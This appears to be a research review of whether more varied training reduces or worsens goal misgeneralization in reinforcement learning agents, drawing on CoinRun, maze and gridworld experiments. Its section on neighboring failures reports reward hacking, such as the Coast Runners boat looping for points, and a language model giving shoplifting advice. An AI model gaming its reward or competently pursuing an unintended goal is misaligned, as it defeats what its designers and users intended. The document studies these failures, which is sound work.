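# Does more diverse training reduce or worsen goal misgeneralization?

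## What goal misgeneralization is, and why training diversity might matter

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in a new situation but uses that competence for something other than what it was rewarded for in training. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward comes from reaching the coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played.

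In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 different levels of a video game in which the goal is to collect a coin. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at the game. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still dodged enemies and got over obstacles, but it mostly ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

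A few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, help describe this failure precisely. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent observes. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action, here 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A *level* is one instance of the environment, with a particular layout, enemies and coin position. The *training distribution* is the set of probabilities with which each level appears during training.

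*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal as a reward function, meaning any rule that assigns a number to each step the agent can take. This lets us score a policy on goals it wasn't trained on. The *intended goal* is the one that the designer wants and that training rewards, which in CoinRun is reaching the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behavior in most training levels but very different behavior in some new ones, such as "move right" in CoinRun. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, an agent that only heads right gets the same reward as one that looks for coins, so even a reward that is correct in every level can fail to favor one over the other.

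That this agent learned "move right" is a hypothesis, and other proxy goals would fit the same footage. For example, it might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right, which supports "move right" over "reach the wall" as the learned goal.

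### Defining the failure

A low score in a new environment does not amount to goal misgeneralization, since an agent that has simply broken down scores badly too. Langosco and colleagues therefore add a condition: the agent's behavior must look like the pursuit of some goal. To make "look like" precise they borrow a test from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. On one explanation τ comes from an *agent*, something that tries to maximize a reward function R. On the other it comes from a *device*, a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions with no aim behind it. Nobody knows in advance which reward function or which rule to consider, so each explanation averages over all the candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

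P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summing over reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summing over devices d

Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Bayes' rule can then be used to infer which goal the policy seems to have.

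The researchers tried the test on a 20 by 20 grid, where each possible goal was a square to reach. One set of trajectories took the shortest path to the goal's old location, although the goal had moved. Another set wandered at random except when it came across a memorized route. Both sets fail at the task, but the test gave the first a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent and the second about 0.07. The researchers wrote the rules behind these trajectories themselves to imitate each kind of failure, so the result is more a check on the definition than evidence about trained systems. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and for CoinRun they argue from behavior, as with the permeable wall.

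Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the probabilities so that their definition covers any learning system. They also require that the system be *capable* of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt could get it to do the task well there more quickly than teaching it from scratch. They call this notion of capability provisional. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but behaves in line with another goal instead.

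The extra requirement changes how some failures are classified. Suppose the coin in the test levels were on a high ledge that the agent could reach only with a kind of jump it never learned. The agent would run to the end of the level and earn nothing, and the agent-or-device test might well classify it as goal-directed. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, because no quick adjustment would get the agent onto the ledge. The real CoinRun agent presumably meets their condition, because stopping at a coin halfway along the level seems to require no skill it lacks.

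In both definitions, a "goal" is only a good description of behavior, and Shah and colleagues state that the model need not represent the goal internally or desire anything. Even so, talking about goals might overinterpret what a small neural network does in situations far from its training. Brown and Young (2026) tested something close to this concern in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in small mazes, some on one object and most on two in succession. They then put each agent into mazes containing two objects, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 object pairs, and counted how often it reached each object first.

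Nothing in training had rewarded consistency across such pairs, so the agents' choices could have been inconsistent. But when Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The mazes are deliberately simple, and the result covers only which object an agent chose more often, not how reliably it did so. Still, it suggests that these agents have something like a stable ranking that holds in situations they have never encountered.

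### Two neighboring failures

In a *capability failure*, the agent no longer acts competently toward any goal. Shah and colleagues show both capability failure and goal misgeneralization in the same agent. The agent's task is to visit colored spheres in a 3D landscape in an order it does not know at the start. It receives a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knows the order is often present, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it shows a capability failure, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replace the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent shows goal misgeneralization. It skillfully follows the anti-expert around every obstacle and collects repeated penalties,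 even though it receives its past rewards as an observation.

The difference affects how bad the outcome can be. An agent that stands still or moves at random in this landscape usually scores 0 or 1, while the one that follows the anti-expert scores far below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence leads to accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states.

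A *wrong reward* is a different problem again, which researchers also call reward misspecification, specification gaming or reward hacking. A well-known example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is a boat in the computer game Coast Runners. According to DeepMind (2020), the designers wanted the boat to finish the race as fast as possible, and they also rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent circled, hitting the same blocks over and over.

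The boat and the CoinRun agent both do something nobody wanted, but the boat scores very well on the reward it trained on, while the CoinRun agent scores badly on its own. The remedy for the boat is to correct its reward, but the CoinRun agent's reward needs no correction. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the boat's feedback was wrong, while the CoinRun agent's was right but consistent with more than one goal.

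Outside games, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a flawed reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained so few harmful requests that "give an informative answer" fit the training as well as the intended goal did, and the model learned that instead. This would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have favored such advice, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. The two problems can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can receive an imperfect goal and then generalize badly from it.

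### Varied training, and two views of what it does

If goal misgeneralization arises because training is consistent with several goals, the obvious response is to change what the agent encounters in training. One of two established techniques for this is *procedural generation*, which means making levels by algorithm. CoinRun generates each level from a number called a seed, and its 2³² possible seeds make the supply of levels practically unlimited. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which algorithms decide the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. This was meant to stop agents from memorizing a few fixed levels, and to let researchers train on some levels and test on others.

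*Domain randomization* comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network in a simulator to locate objects on a real table. They randomized the textures, lights, camera position and clutter on the table rather than trying to make the simulator realistic, hoping that the real world would look to the network like another variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters on average. In reinforcement learning, the term has come to mean training on levels drawn at random from a fixed, deliberately varied distribution, with the aim of doing well on average across them. Procedural generation can supply these levels, so the two techniques combine easily.

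Varied levels alone did not prevent goal misgeneralization in the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues took the game from Procgen, which its designers built for diversity, and generated 100,000 levels in which hardly anything stayed fixed except the coin's position. There are two opposing answers to whether more diversity would have helped.

One view is that more diverse training makes goal misgeneralization rarer. An agent keeps a proxy goal through training only while it coincides with the intended goal, and more varied training includes more situations where the two differ and pursuing the proxy earns less reward. Shah and colleagues list more diverse training data first among their general remedies. Like Langosco and colleagues, they found that varying the coin's position in training made CoinRun agents much more likely to go for the coin.

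More diverse training can instead make the problem worse. An agent can't competently pursue the wrong goal outside its training environment unless it is competent there, and varied training produces that competence. Richer environments also offer more proxy goals to learn. This view also comes from the paper by Langosco and colleagues, who list a sufficiently diverse training environment as a likely prerequisite for goal misgeneralization and describe complex environments as "rife with proxies".

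## Three things that "more diverse training" can mean

"More diverse" training means something different in each of these views. The hopeful view depends on levels in which the proxy goal and the intended goal differ, while the worried view depends only on training being richer in general. Training can be diverse in one way but not in another, so it helps to separate three kinds of diversity.

The *number of levels* is how many different levels the agent trains on. *Separating variation* is variation that makes the proxy goal and the intended goal diverge during training. *Task breadth* is how many different tasks, each with its own reward, one agent trains on.

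A small maze game built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrates the differences. A mouse moves around a 13 by 13 grid with walls and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode (one attempt at a level). In most or all of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal for "go to the cheese". The game simplifies a maze from Langosco and colleagues, whose agent learned to run to the corner where the cheese had always been and kept doing so after they moved the cheese.

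Suppose that training begins with 1,000 such mazes, all with the cheese in the corner. They also contain some keys and locked chests, which are worth nothing for now. Each kind of diversity can then rise on its own:

- To raise the number of levels, generate 99,000 more mazes with new walls and new starting positions for the mouse, but leave the cheese in the corner. The mouse still has one task, and the corner is still always the right place to go.
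- To raise separating variation, keep the original 1,000 mazes and move the cheese out of the corner in 100 of them. There are no more mazes than before and no new task, but running to the corner now sometimes earns nothing.
- To raise task breadth, keep the original 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the corner, but reward the mouse for opening chests in half of the episodes, with a signal that shows which task is on. The mouse has to learn more, yet in none of the mazes does going to the cheese differ from going to the corner.

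Outside a constructed example, the three often change together. The original Maze game in Procgen puts the cheese in a random spot, so generating more levels also adds separating variation, and Langosco and colleagues had to modify the game to remove it. Generating more CoinRun levels adds none, because the coin is always at the same end. "More procedural generation" can therefore affect an agent's goal in different ways, depending on which features the generator varies.

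Of the three kinds of diversity, the game experiments cover task breadth least. In the standard Procgen experiments, each agent trains on only one of the 16 games, so the size of the suite adds no task breadth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise trained separate agents for their three maze tasks. Arguments about task breadth mostly concern larger systems, and most of the evidence comes from language models.

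### What the number of levels does

The clearest experimental evidence is on the number of levels. In their CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in how many levels they could play. Eight had fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new random level in every episode and encountered about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so those with fewer levels replayed each one more often. The researchers then tested each agent for 10,000 episodes on levels from its training set and another 10,000 on new levels, and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

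The quantity of interest is *overfitting*, the amount by which an agent does better on its training levels than on new levels from the same generator. The researchers ran the experiment with a small neural network and again with a deeper one called IMPALA. These are some of the average scores, as percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
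|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but failed about a third of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues describe the small network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The deeper network needed fewer levels, and by 4,000 the gap between its success rates on training and new levels had shrunk to about two percentage points. The number of levels needed to generalize well therefore depends on the learner as well as the game.

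It also depends a lot on the game. The same researchers tested agents in random mazes where they could see only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around them. With 16,000 mazes, agents solved 99% of the training mazes but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes.

The later Procgen study extended the experiment to all 16 games, with agents trained for 200 million time steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. They also trained agents on the same levels in the same order every time. In most games, these agents became good at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

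In many of the games, a larger training set also improved scores on the training levels, once the set passed a certain size. This is surprising because in ordinary supervised learning, more examples usually make the training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a curriculum. An agent that learns a general skill on the easy levels can use it on the hard ones, while training on few levels puts less pressure on an agent to learn the skill.

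An agent that is bad at everything has no gap between its scores on training levels and new levels, so a small gap doesn't always mean that an agent has learned something general. A large gap can also leave it unclear how much skill, if any, carries over to new levels. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) compares agents' scores with the score from acting at random. In the Procgen game Heist, agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels, where random play scored 3.54. On new levels they averaged 3.00, no better than the 3.15 from random play. Agents like these can't yet show goal misgeneralization on new levels, because that would require them to pursue the wrong goal competently.

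Training on more levels therefore makes agents more competent on levels they have never played. But these results can't show whether an agent learned the wrong goal, because the test levels in both studies came from the same generator as the training levels. In CoinRun, the coin was at the far right of every test level too. An agent that learned only to go right and one that learned to get the coin would therefore get the same score on all 10,000 test episodes, so the 98% in the table is equally good evidence for either.

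The limitation is built into the protocol, which is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports on agents trained on the first 200 levels of each Procgen game and then given an unlimited number of later ones. *DiscoGen* (2026), a paper on generating machine-learning research tasks by algorithm, describes the benefit of procedural generation as generalizing over a distribution of levels rather than fitting the levels seen. That is accurate, but the position of CoinRun's coin is a property of the distribution, so an agent that has generalized perfectly over the distribution may well have learned to rely on it.

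### A hundred thousand levels with the coin at the end

Finding out which goal an agent has learned requires testing it on levels from outside the training distribution, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. They trained their agents on 100,000 levels, over six times the largest fixed set in the earlier CoinRun study and well past the point where that study's deeper network stopped overfitting. A shortage of levels therefore probably doesn't explain why their agents ran past the coin.

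In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A CoinRun level is a fairly narrow strip, so an agent that travels along it will often hit the coin by accident, even if it hasn't learned to look for coins. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple policy that ignores the screen and picks at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

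The trained agent's advantage is less than four percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues think its skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain all of it. They also show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lies on the ground behind it. Their paper promotes a proprietary method for fixing this problem, so they had a reason to want the ordinary agent to look bad. Still, they followed the published training recipe, and their result agrees with what Langosco and colleagues found independently.

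Such agents may still be drawn slightly to the coin, though not nearly enough to get it reliably. As a different comparison, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Their agents missed it somewhat less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end.

These experiments show that training on a very large number of levels is not enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. The number of levels could conceivably make agents prefer the coin slightly more or slightly less. Neither team tested this by comparing agents trained on few and many levels with the coin moved. But training on more levels of this sort never rewards an agent for preferring the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing the failure takes "diversity of a different sort", and moving the coin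 in a small share of the training levels did make a large difference.

### Which levels separate two goals

Separating variation needs a more exact definition because it isn't always obvious whether a level separates two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by asking what would happen to an agent that pursued the proxy goal as well as possible.

Let R be the intended goal, R′ the proxy goal, π a policy and θ a level. V_R(π, θ) stands for the *expected return*, the total reward that π can expect in θ when R determines the rewards. Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so cheese that the mouse reaches on step d is worth γ^(d−1). The two kinds of level are then:

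- θ is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes V_R′(π, θ) also maximizes V_R(π, θ).
- θ is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that maximizes V_R′(π, θ) has a V_R(π, θ) more than C below the best possible value, where C is zero or some positive number.

In a non-distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also pursues the intended goal perfectly, so training there never discourages the proxy. In a distinguishing level, an agent can do as well as possible on the proxy and still lose more than C on the intended goal. The definition depends only on whether pursuing the proxy hurts the intended goal, not the reverse, because this harm is what allows training to discourage the proxy.

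If C is zero, every level falls into one of the two classes. With a larger C, there can be levels in between, where pursuing the proxy reduces performance, but not by much.

Three mazes illustrate the definitions. In each, the mouse needs 11 steps to reach the cheese and γ is 0.99, so the best possible return is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the same policies are best for both goals and the maze is non-distinguishing.

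**The cheese is in a side passage.** The mouse can reach the corner without passing the cheese. One of the best policies for the proxy goal is to run to the corner and stay there until time runs out after 128 steps. This policy earns 0 for the intended goal, when the mouse could have earned 0.90, so the maze is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.90.

**The cheese blocks the only corridor to the corner.** This maze is distinguishing by the definition, even though a mouse heading for the corner can't avoid the cheese. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so no policy gets to the corner, and all policies tie for best on the proxy goal with a score of zero. One of these policies is to sit still, which also scores zero on the intended goal.

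A maze can meet the definition without penalizing an agent that pursues the proxy. In the maze with the blocked corridor, a mouse with a fixed habit of heading for the corner would set off down the corridor, run into the cheese and collect the full reward, so training there would not correct the habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this in their full term, "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", which requires only that *some* ideal pursuer of the proxy does badly. Similarly, moving the coin in CoinRun gives training a chance to penalize the wrong goal, but the policy that only moves right still got the coin, and so avoided the penalty, in over half of the levels.

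The probability that a level drawn for training is C-distinguishing, written α, measures how much of this variation the training distribution contains. In CoinRun with the coin always at the end, α is zero for the proxy goal "move right". Theorems about when goal misgeneralization is possible use α, as do experiments that measure how much separating variation is enough.

To control α, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote two level generators for each game. One always puts the cheese in the corner, and the other puts it in a random open square. Each training level comes from the random generator with probability α and from the corner generator otherwise. The true share of distinguishing levels is slightly smaller than α, because the random square is occasionally the corner itself or a square that walls cut off from the mouse. If the mouse can't reach the cheese, every policy is equally good for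 the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing.

The classification is rougher in more complicated tasks. In their game with keys and chests, the intended goal is to open chests, which uses up one key per chest, and the proxy goal also rewards picking up keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, collecting every key is nearly always sensible, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, it usually means long detours for keys that will never be used. The researchers treat levels with few keys as non-distinguishing and levels with many keys as distinguishing, although the exact classification of a level also depends on its layout.

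The number of levels has little to do with separating variation. The corner generator can place a wall in any of the other 168 squares, independently of the rest, which allows more than 10⁵⁰ layouts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used domain randomization, generating new mazes for every round of training, so their agents could hardly have memorized them. When α was zero, the agents still learned to go to the corner. This agrees with the CoinRun result, here with a practically unlimited supply of levels.

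The number of levels does matter when α is small but above zero. Suppose one level in a thousand is distinguishing. A fixed training set of 100 levels has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the agent never encounters a level where the proxy fails. A set of 100,000 will contain about 100. Adding levels can therefore expose the agent to rare distinguishing levels, but only if the generator produces them.

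α is specific to a pair of goals. Another of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games adds a dish to the maze, and its non-distinguishing generator puts the cheese and the dish together at a random spot. Nearly all of these mazes in which the mouse can reach the cheese are distinguishing if the proxy goal is "go to the corner", so α is close to one. For the same mazes, α is exactly zero if the proxy is "go to the dish", because none of them are distinguishing.

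## How varied training separates the intended goal from its proxy

The case for diversity rests on distinguishing levels. An agent that pursues the proxy goal can lose reward in such levels, and training turns lost reward into changed behavior. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some training levels make the proxy goal and the intended goal disagree.
2. The reward is right in those levels.
3. Those levels are frequent enough to change the policy.
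4. The learner can represent the intended goal.

If no training level separates the intended goal from its proxy, the agent is never penalized for pursuing the proxy, as happened with the 100,000 CoinRun levels. If some levels do separate them but give the wrong reward, training penalizes the wrong behavior. If separating levels are too rare, the penalty may be too weak to have an effect. And if the agent can't represent the intended goal, penalizing the proxy can't teach it that goal.

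### How reward penalizes a proxy goal

An example from Shah and colleagues, which involves no neural network, shows how data can rule out goals. An AI assistant learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices. It scores each flight by weighting its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it accepts any weights that reproduce her choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. In both choices the assistant observes, she takes the only non-stop flight, which happens to be at night. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also fit these choices, and an assistant that settles on them will book expensive night flights.

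Suppose the assistant also sees Alice choose the cheaper of two non-stop daytime flights, priced at 3 and 7. The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict that she would choose the more expensive one, so the assistant has to rule them out, along with all other weights that favor a higher price.

A reinforcement learning agent doesn't drop a goal after one failure. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Each agent has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward is still to come. After each stretch of play, PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if they led to less.

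An agent that has learned to move right might then encounter a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along. If it jumps past the coin and reaches the wall, its critic predicts a reward there. No reward arrives, so PPO makes the actions that led past the coin slightly less probable. Langosco and colleagues checked for this prediction on 950 images from the game. The critic's prediction was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and it made no discernible difference whether a coin was visible.

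In another level, the agent hits a misplaced coin by accident. The reward comes sooner than the critic predicted, so PPO makes the actions that led to it more likely. The levels where this happens have little in common except a nearby coin, so over many of them the agent should learn to respond to the coin.

Ordinary levels don't push the agent back toward the proxy of going to the end, because the coin is there too. But the incentive to go to the coin instead can be very small. If 2% of levels have a misplaced coin and the agent hits half of those coins by accident, an agent that ignores coins loses an average of only 0.1 out of a possible 10 points per level.

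The agent also has to be able to represent the goal. Langosco and colleagues' agents, for example, had no memory of earlier frames, so no reward could have taught them to visit two coins in the order they had just flashed. But agents do seem able to represent the goals in these experiments. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew every training maze from the generator that puts the cheese in a random square, their agents learned to go to the cheese.

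### Moving the coin in training

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different fractions of their training levels. They then tested all the agents with randomly placed coins and counted how often each one missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Agents trained with random placement in about 2% of 100,000 levels did this far less often than agents trained with none, and more randomization reduced it further. The researchers also counted how often each agent died or got stuck in levels like those from training, to distinguish incompetence from pursuit of the wrong goal.

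Agents that never saw a misplaced coin in training did only slightly better than a baseline agent that couldn't see the coin. Agents trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels did much better than the baseline, which suggests that they were reacting to the coin rather than hitting it by accident.

Shah and colleagues ran a similar check by making the coin invisible. An agent trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it had apparently been collecting misplaced coins by accident.

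They also repeated the main experiment with another training algorithm, V-MPO, a network with memory and almost 100 million levels. In each setting, they placed the coin at a random point between a given position and the end of the level, then let it drop onto something solid. They trained ten agents per setting, kept the best-scoring version of each and tested it for 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

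Langosco and colleagues rarely moved the coin from the end of the level, but when they did, it could land anywhere. Shah and colleagues moved it often, but only over a short stretch. In their experiment, the possible positions were 10% of the level's length apart, so in the 20% setting the coin was presumably short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels.

The penalty for missing coins can't fully explain the result with the short stretch. An agent could have earned full reward in training by running to the last fifth of the level and only then looking for a coin. Such an agent would ignore a coin in the middle of the level, but the trained agents collected it. Something about the game or the learner must have made "go to the coin" easier to learn than "go to the coin if it is near the end".

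### Variation that arises during play

Longer episodes, as well as the level generator, can supply the variation that separates the intended goal from its proxy. Shah and colleagues used longer episodes to do this in a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the monster and the shield disappear instead. Shields earn no points themselves, so the best policy is to collect them while there are monsters around and go for apples once the monsters are gone.

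The researchers trained ten agents on each of three episode lengths (25, 100 and 200 steps), giving each agent at least 3 billion steps of training. They tested all the agents on 200-step episodes and left out the best and worst agent from each group of ten.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so in episodes that short, an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. In the longer test, agents often destroyed all the monsters. Those trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

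The agents trained on short episodes had enough information to tell the two goals apart, since they had earned points for apples and never for a shield. But preferring shields lowered their score so little in 25 steps that training barely discouraged it, and they ended up with something between the two goals. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so we can't use the game to estimate how common it is. Longer episodes also change other things, such as how long a shield stays useful. Still, agents trained on 100 and 200 steps behaved similarly, which suggests that an agent needs some experience of a situation that separates the two goals, but not of everything in the test.

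In Tree Gridworld, another of their games, the agent's own success creates the situation that separates the intended goal from its proxy. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops on a 10 by 10 grid with at most ten trees. It never stops learning, and the game never resets. New trees grow faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

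At first, the agent is so bad at chopping trees that it has to improve whether the goal is to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. Once it is good enough, it clears the grid, and its reward stays close to zero for a long time. Although the reward is correct throughout, the agent learns to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remain only after this loss. When the researchers reduced the one-in-a-million chance of regrowth to zero, the agent still cleared the grid, and the trees never grew back.

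### A corner that keeps its pull

Varying the position of the reward worked less well in Langosco and colleagues' maze. They trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 (always in the corner) to 16. They then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, which agrees with the CoinRun results, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner already didn't always lead to the cheese in training.

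A slightly more complex proxy goal may explain it. Going to the exact corner doesn't always work in these mazes, but going to the corner region and then to the cheese does. A mouse with that goal would earn full reward in training and still head the wrong way when the cheese is at the other end of the maze. Widening the region therefore removes the simplest proxy but leaves a similar one that fails only in mazes that training doesn't include.

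Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments also suggest that goals can change gradually. They tested one trained agent from each setting in 122 versions of a maze that differed only in the cheese's position. As the share of distinguishing levels in training rose, agents generally succeeded with more of the 122 positions, although some still had blind spots. One agent per setting is too few to say much about individual blind spots, but the overall pattern doesn't look like a sudden switch from pursuing the corner to pursuing the cheese.

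Agents trained with few or no distinguishing mazes scored poorly on reaching the cheese but well on the proxy goal of reaching the corner, so their failure wasn't simply a loss of skill. The proxy score was not used in training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also placed the cheese within a region around the corner in a share α of training mazes, and exactly in the corner in the rest. Agents trained by domain randomization did badly when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, whatever the size of the region. This suggests that widening the region doesn't help much if the agent rarely encounters cheese outside the corner. Training methods that return to mazes where the agent falls far short of the best possible score showed it cheese outside the corner more often, and in some cases the agents learned to find cheese anywhere. Cheese near the corner can therefore be enough to teach the intended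 goal if the agent encounters it often enough.

### Why the coin may have been easier than the cheese

A little variation was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze, perhaps partly because Langosco and colleagues varied different things in the two games. When they moved the coin, even in only 2% of levels, it could land anywhere, so no part of the level was sure to contain it. In the maze, the cheese always stayed within one region.

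That doesn't explain why Shah and colleagues' agents learned so much from coins in the last fifth of the level. Those agents had a different algorithm, memory and supply of levels from the agents in the maze experiment, and any of these differences could explain the result. None of the experiments compares the two games with everything else equal, so the following explanations are conjecture.

The layout of the games may matter. An agent running through a CoinRun level passes fairly close to the coin wherever it is, so it needs only a short detour to collect it. A detour that works near the end of the level will probably work in the middle too. The agent also hits many misplaced coins by accident, and each of these rewards helps it learn.

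A mouse in a maze has to choose the right branch early. Langosco and colleagues used mazes generated by Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. If the cheese is always near the upper right corner, the mouse can often get most of the turns right by heading for that corner, and the cheese's exact position matters only toward the end. The mouse then gets little practice in finding routes to other parts of the maze, so some of what looks like a wrong goal may be a lack of skill in finding those routes.

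A feature that already earns reward may also make it harder for an agent to learn a second one. Brown and Young found this interference in agents they trained on two objects in succession. When the second object shared its color or shape with the first, agents came to value the shared feature more and valued the new feature much less than when the two objects had nothing in common.

Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model of how such preferences form. Each object has a value v, which is the sum of the values of its features, and the agent goes to a lone object with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). In the model, training on an object changes the values of its features at a rate proportional to

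(1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)),

where τ is a small positive constant that limits how large v can grow. When v is 0, the agent reaches the object half of the time, and σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is 0.25. When v is 4, the agent already reaches it 98% of the time, and the product falls to about 0.018. Learning is then about 14 times slower, even before the factor with τ slows it down further. If a familiar color already makes v large, training therefore adds little value to an unfamiliar shape.

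Something similar could happen in the maze, because a mouse that already finds nearly all the cheese by heading for the corner has little to gain from paying attention to the cheese itself. But Brown and Young's agents learned about colors and shapes, not locations, and they trained on one object after the other rather than on a mixture of levels. A version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' preferences almost as well, so the order probably explains only a small part of those preferences.

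Abdel Sadek and colleagues' game with the cheese and the dish gives more direct evidence that prominent features matter. The agent observes the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids that show where things are. When the dish, like the cheese, appeared in one grid, agents trained by domain randomization were somewhat robust even if few training mazes separated the two objects. In the main experiments, the dish appeared in six grids. The extra copies added no information but made these agents much more likely to misgeneralize. How much the training must separate the goal from its proxy therefore depends partly on how prominent the proxy is.

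It isn't always obvious which feature will stand out to an agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it followed color more than shape. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than color, although both teams used image-processing networks and simple mazes.

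### When the reward is wrong in unusual levels

In all of these experiments, the reward remains correct when the level changes. CoinRun gives 10 points when the character reaches the coin, wherever the coin is. Outside games, the reward is often a rule that someone wrote for ordinary situations, and it may be wrong in unusual ones.

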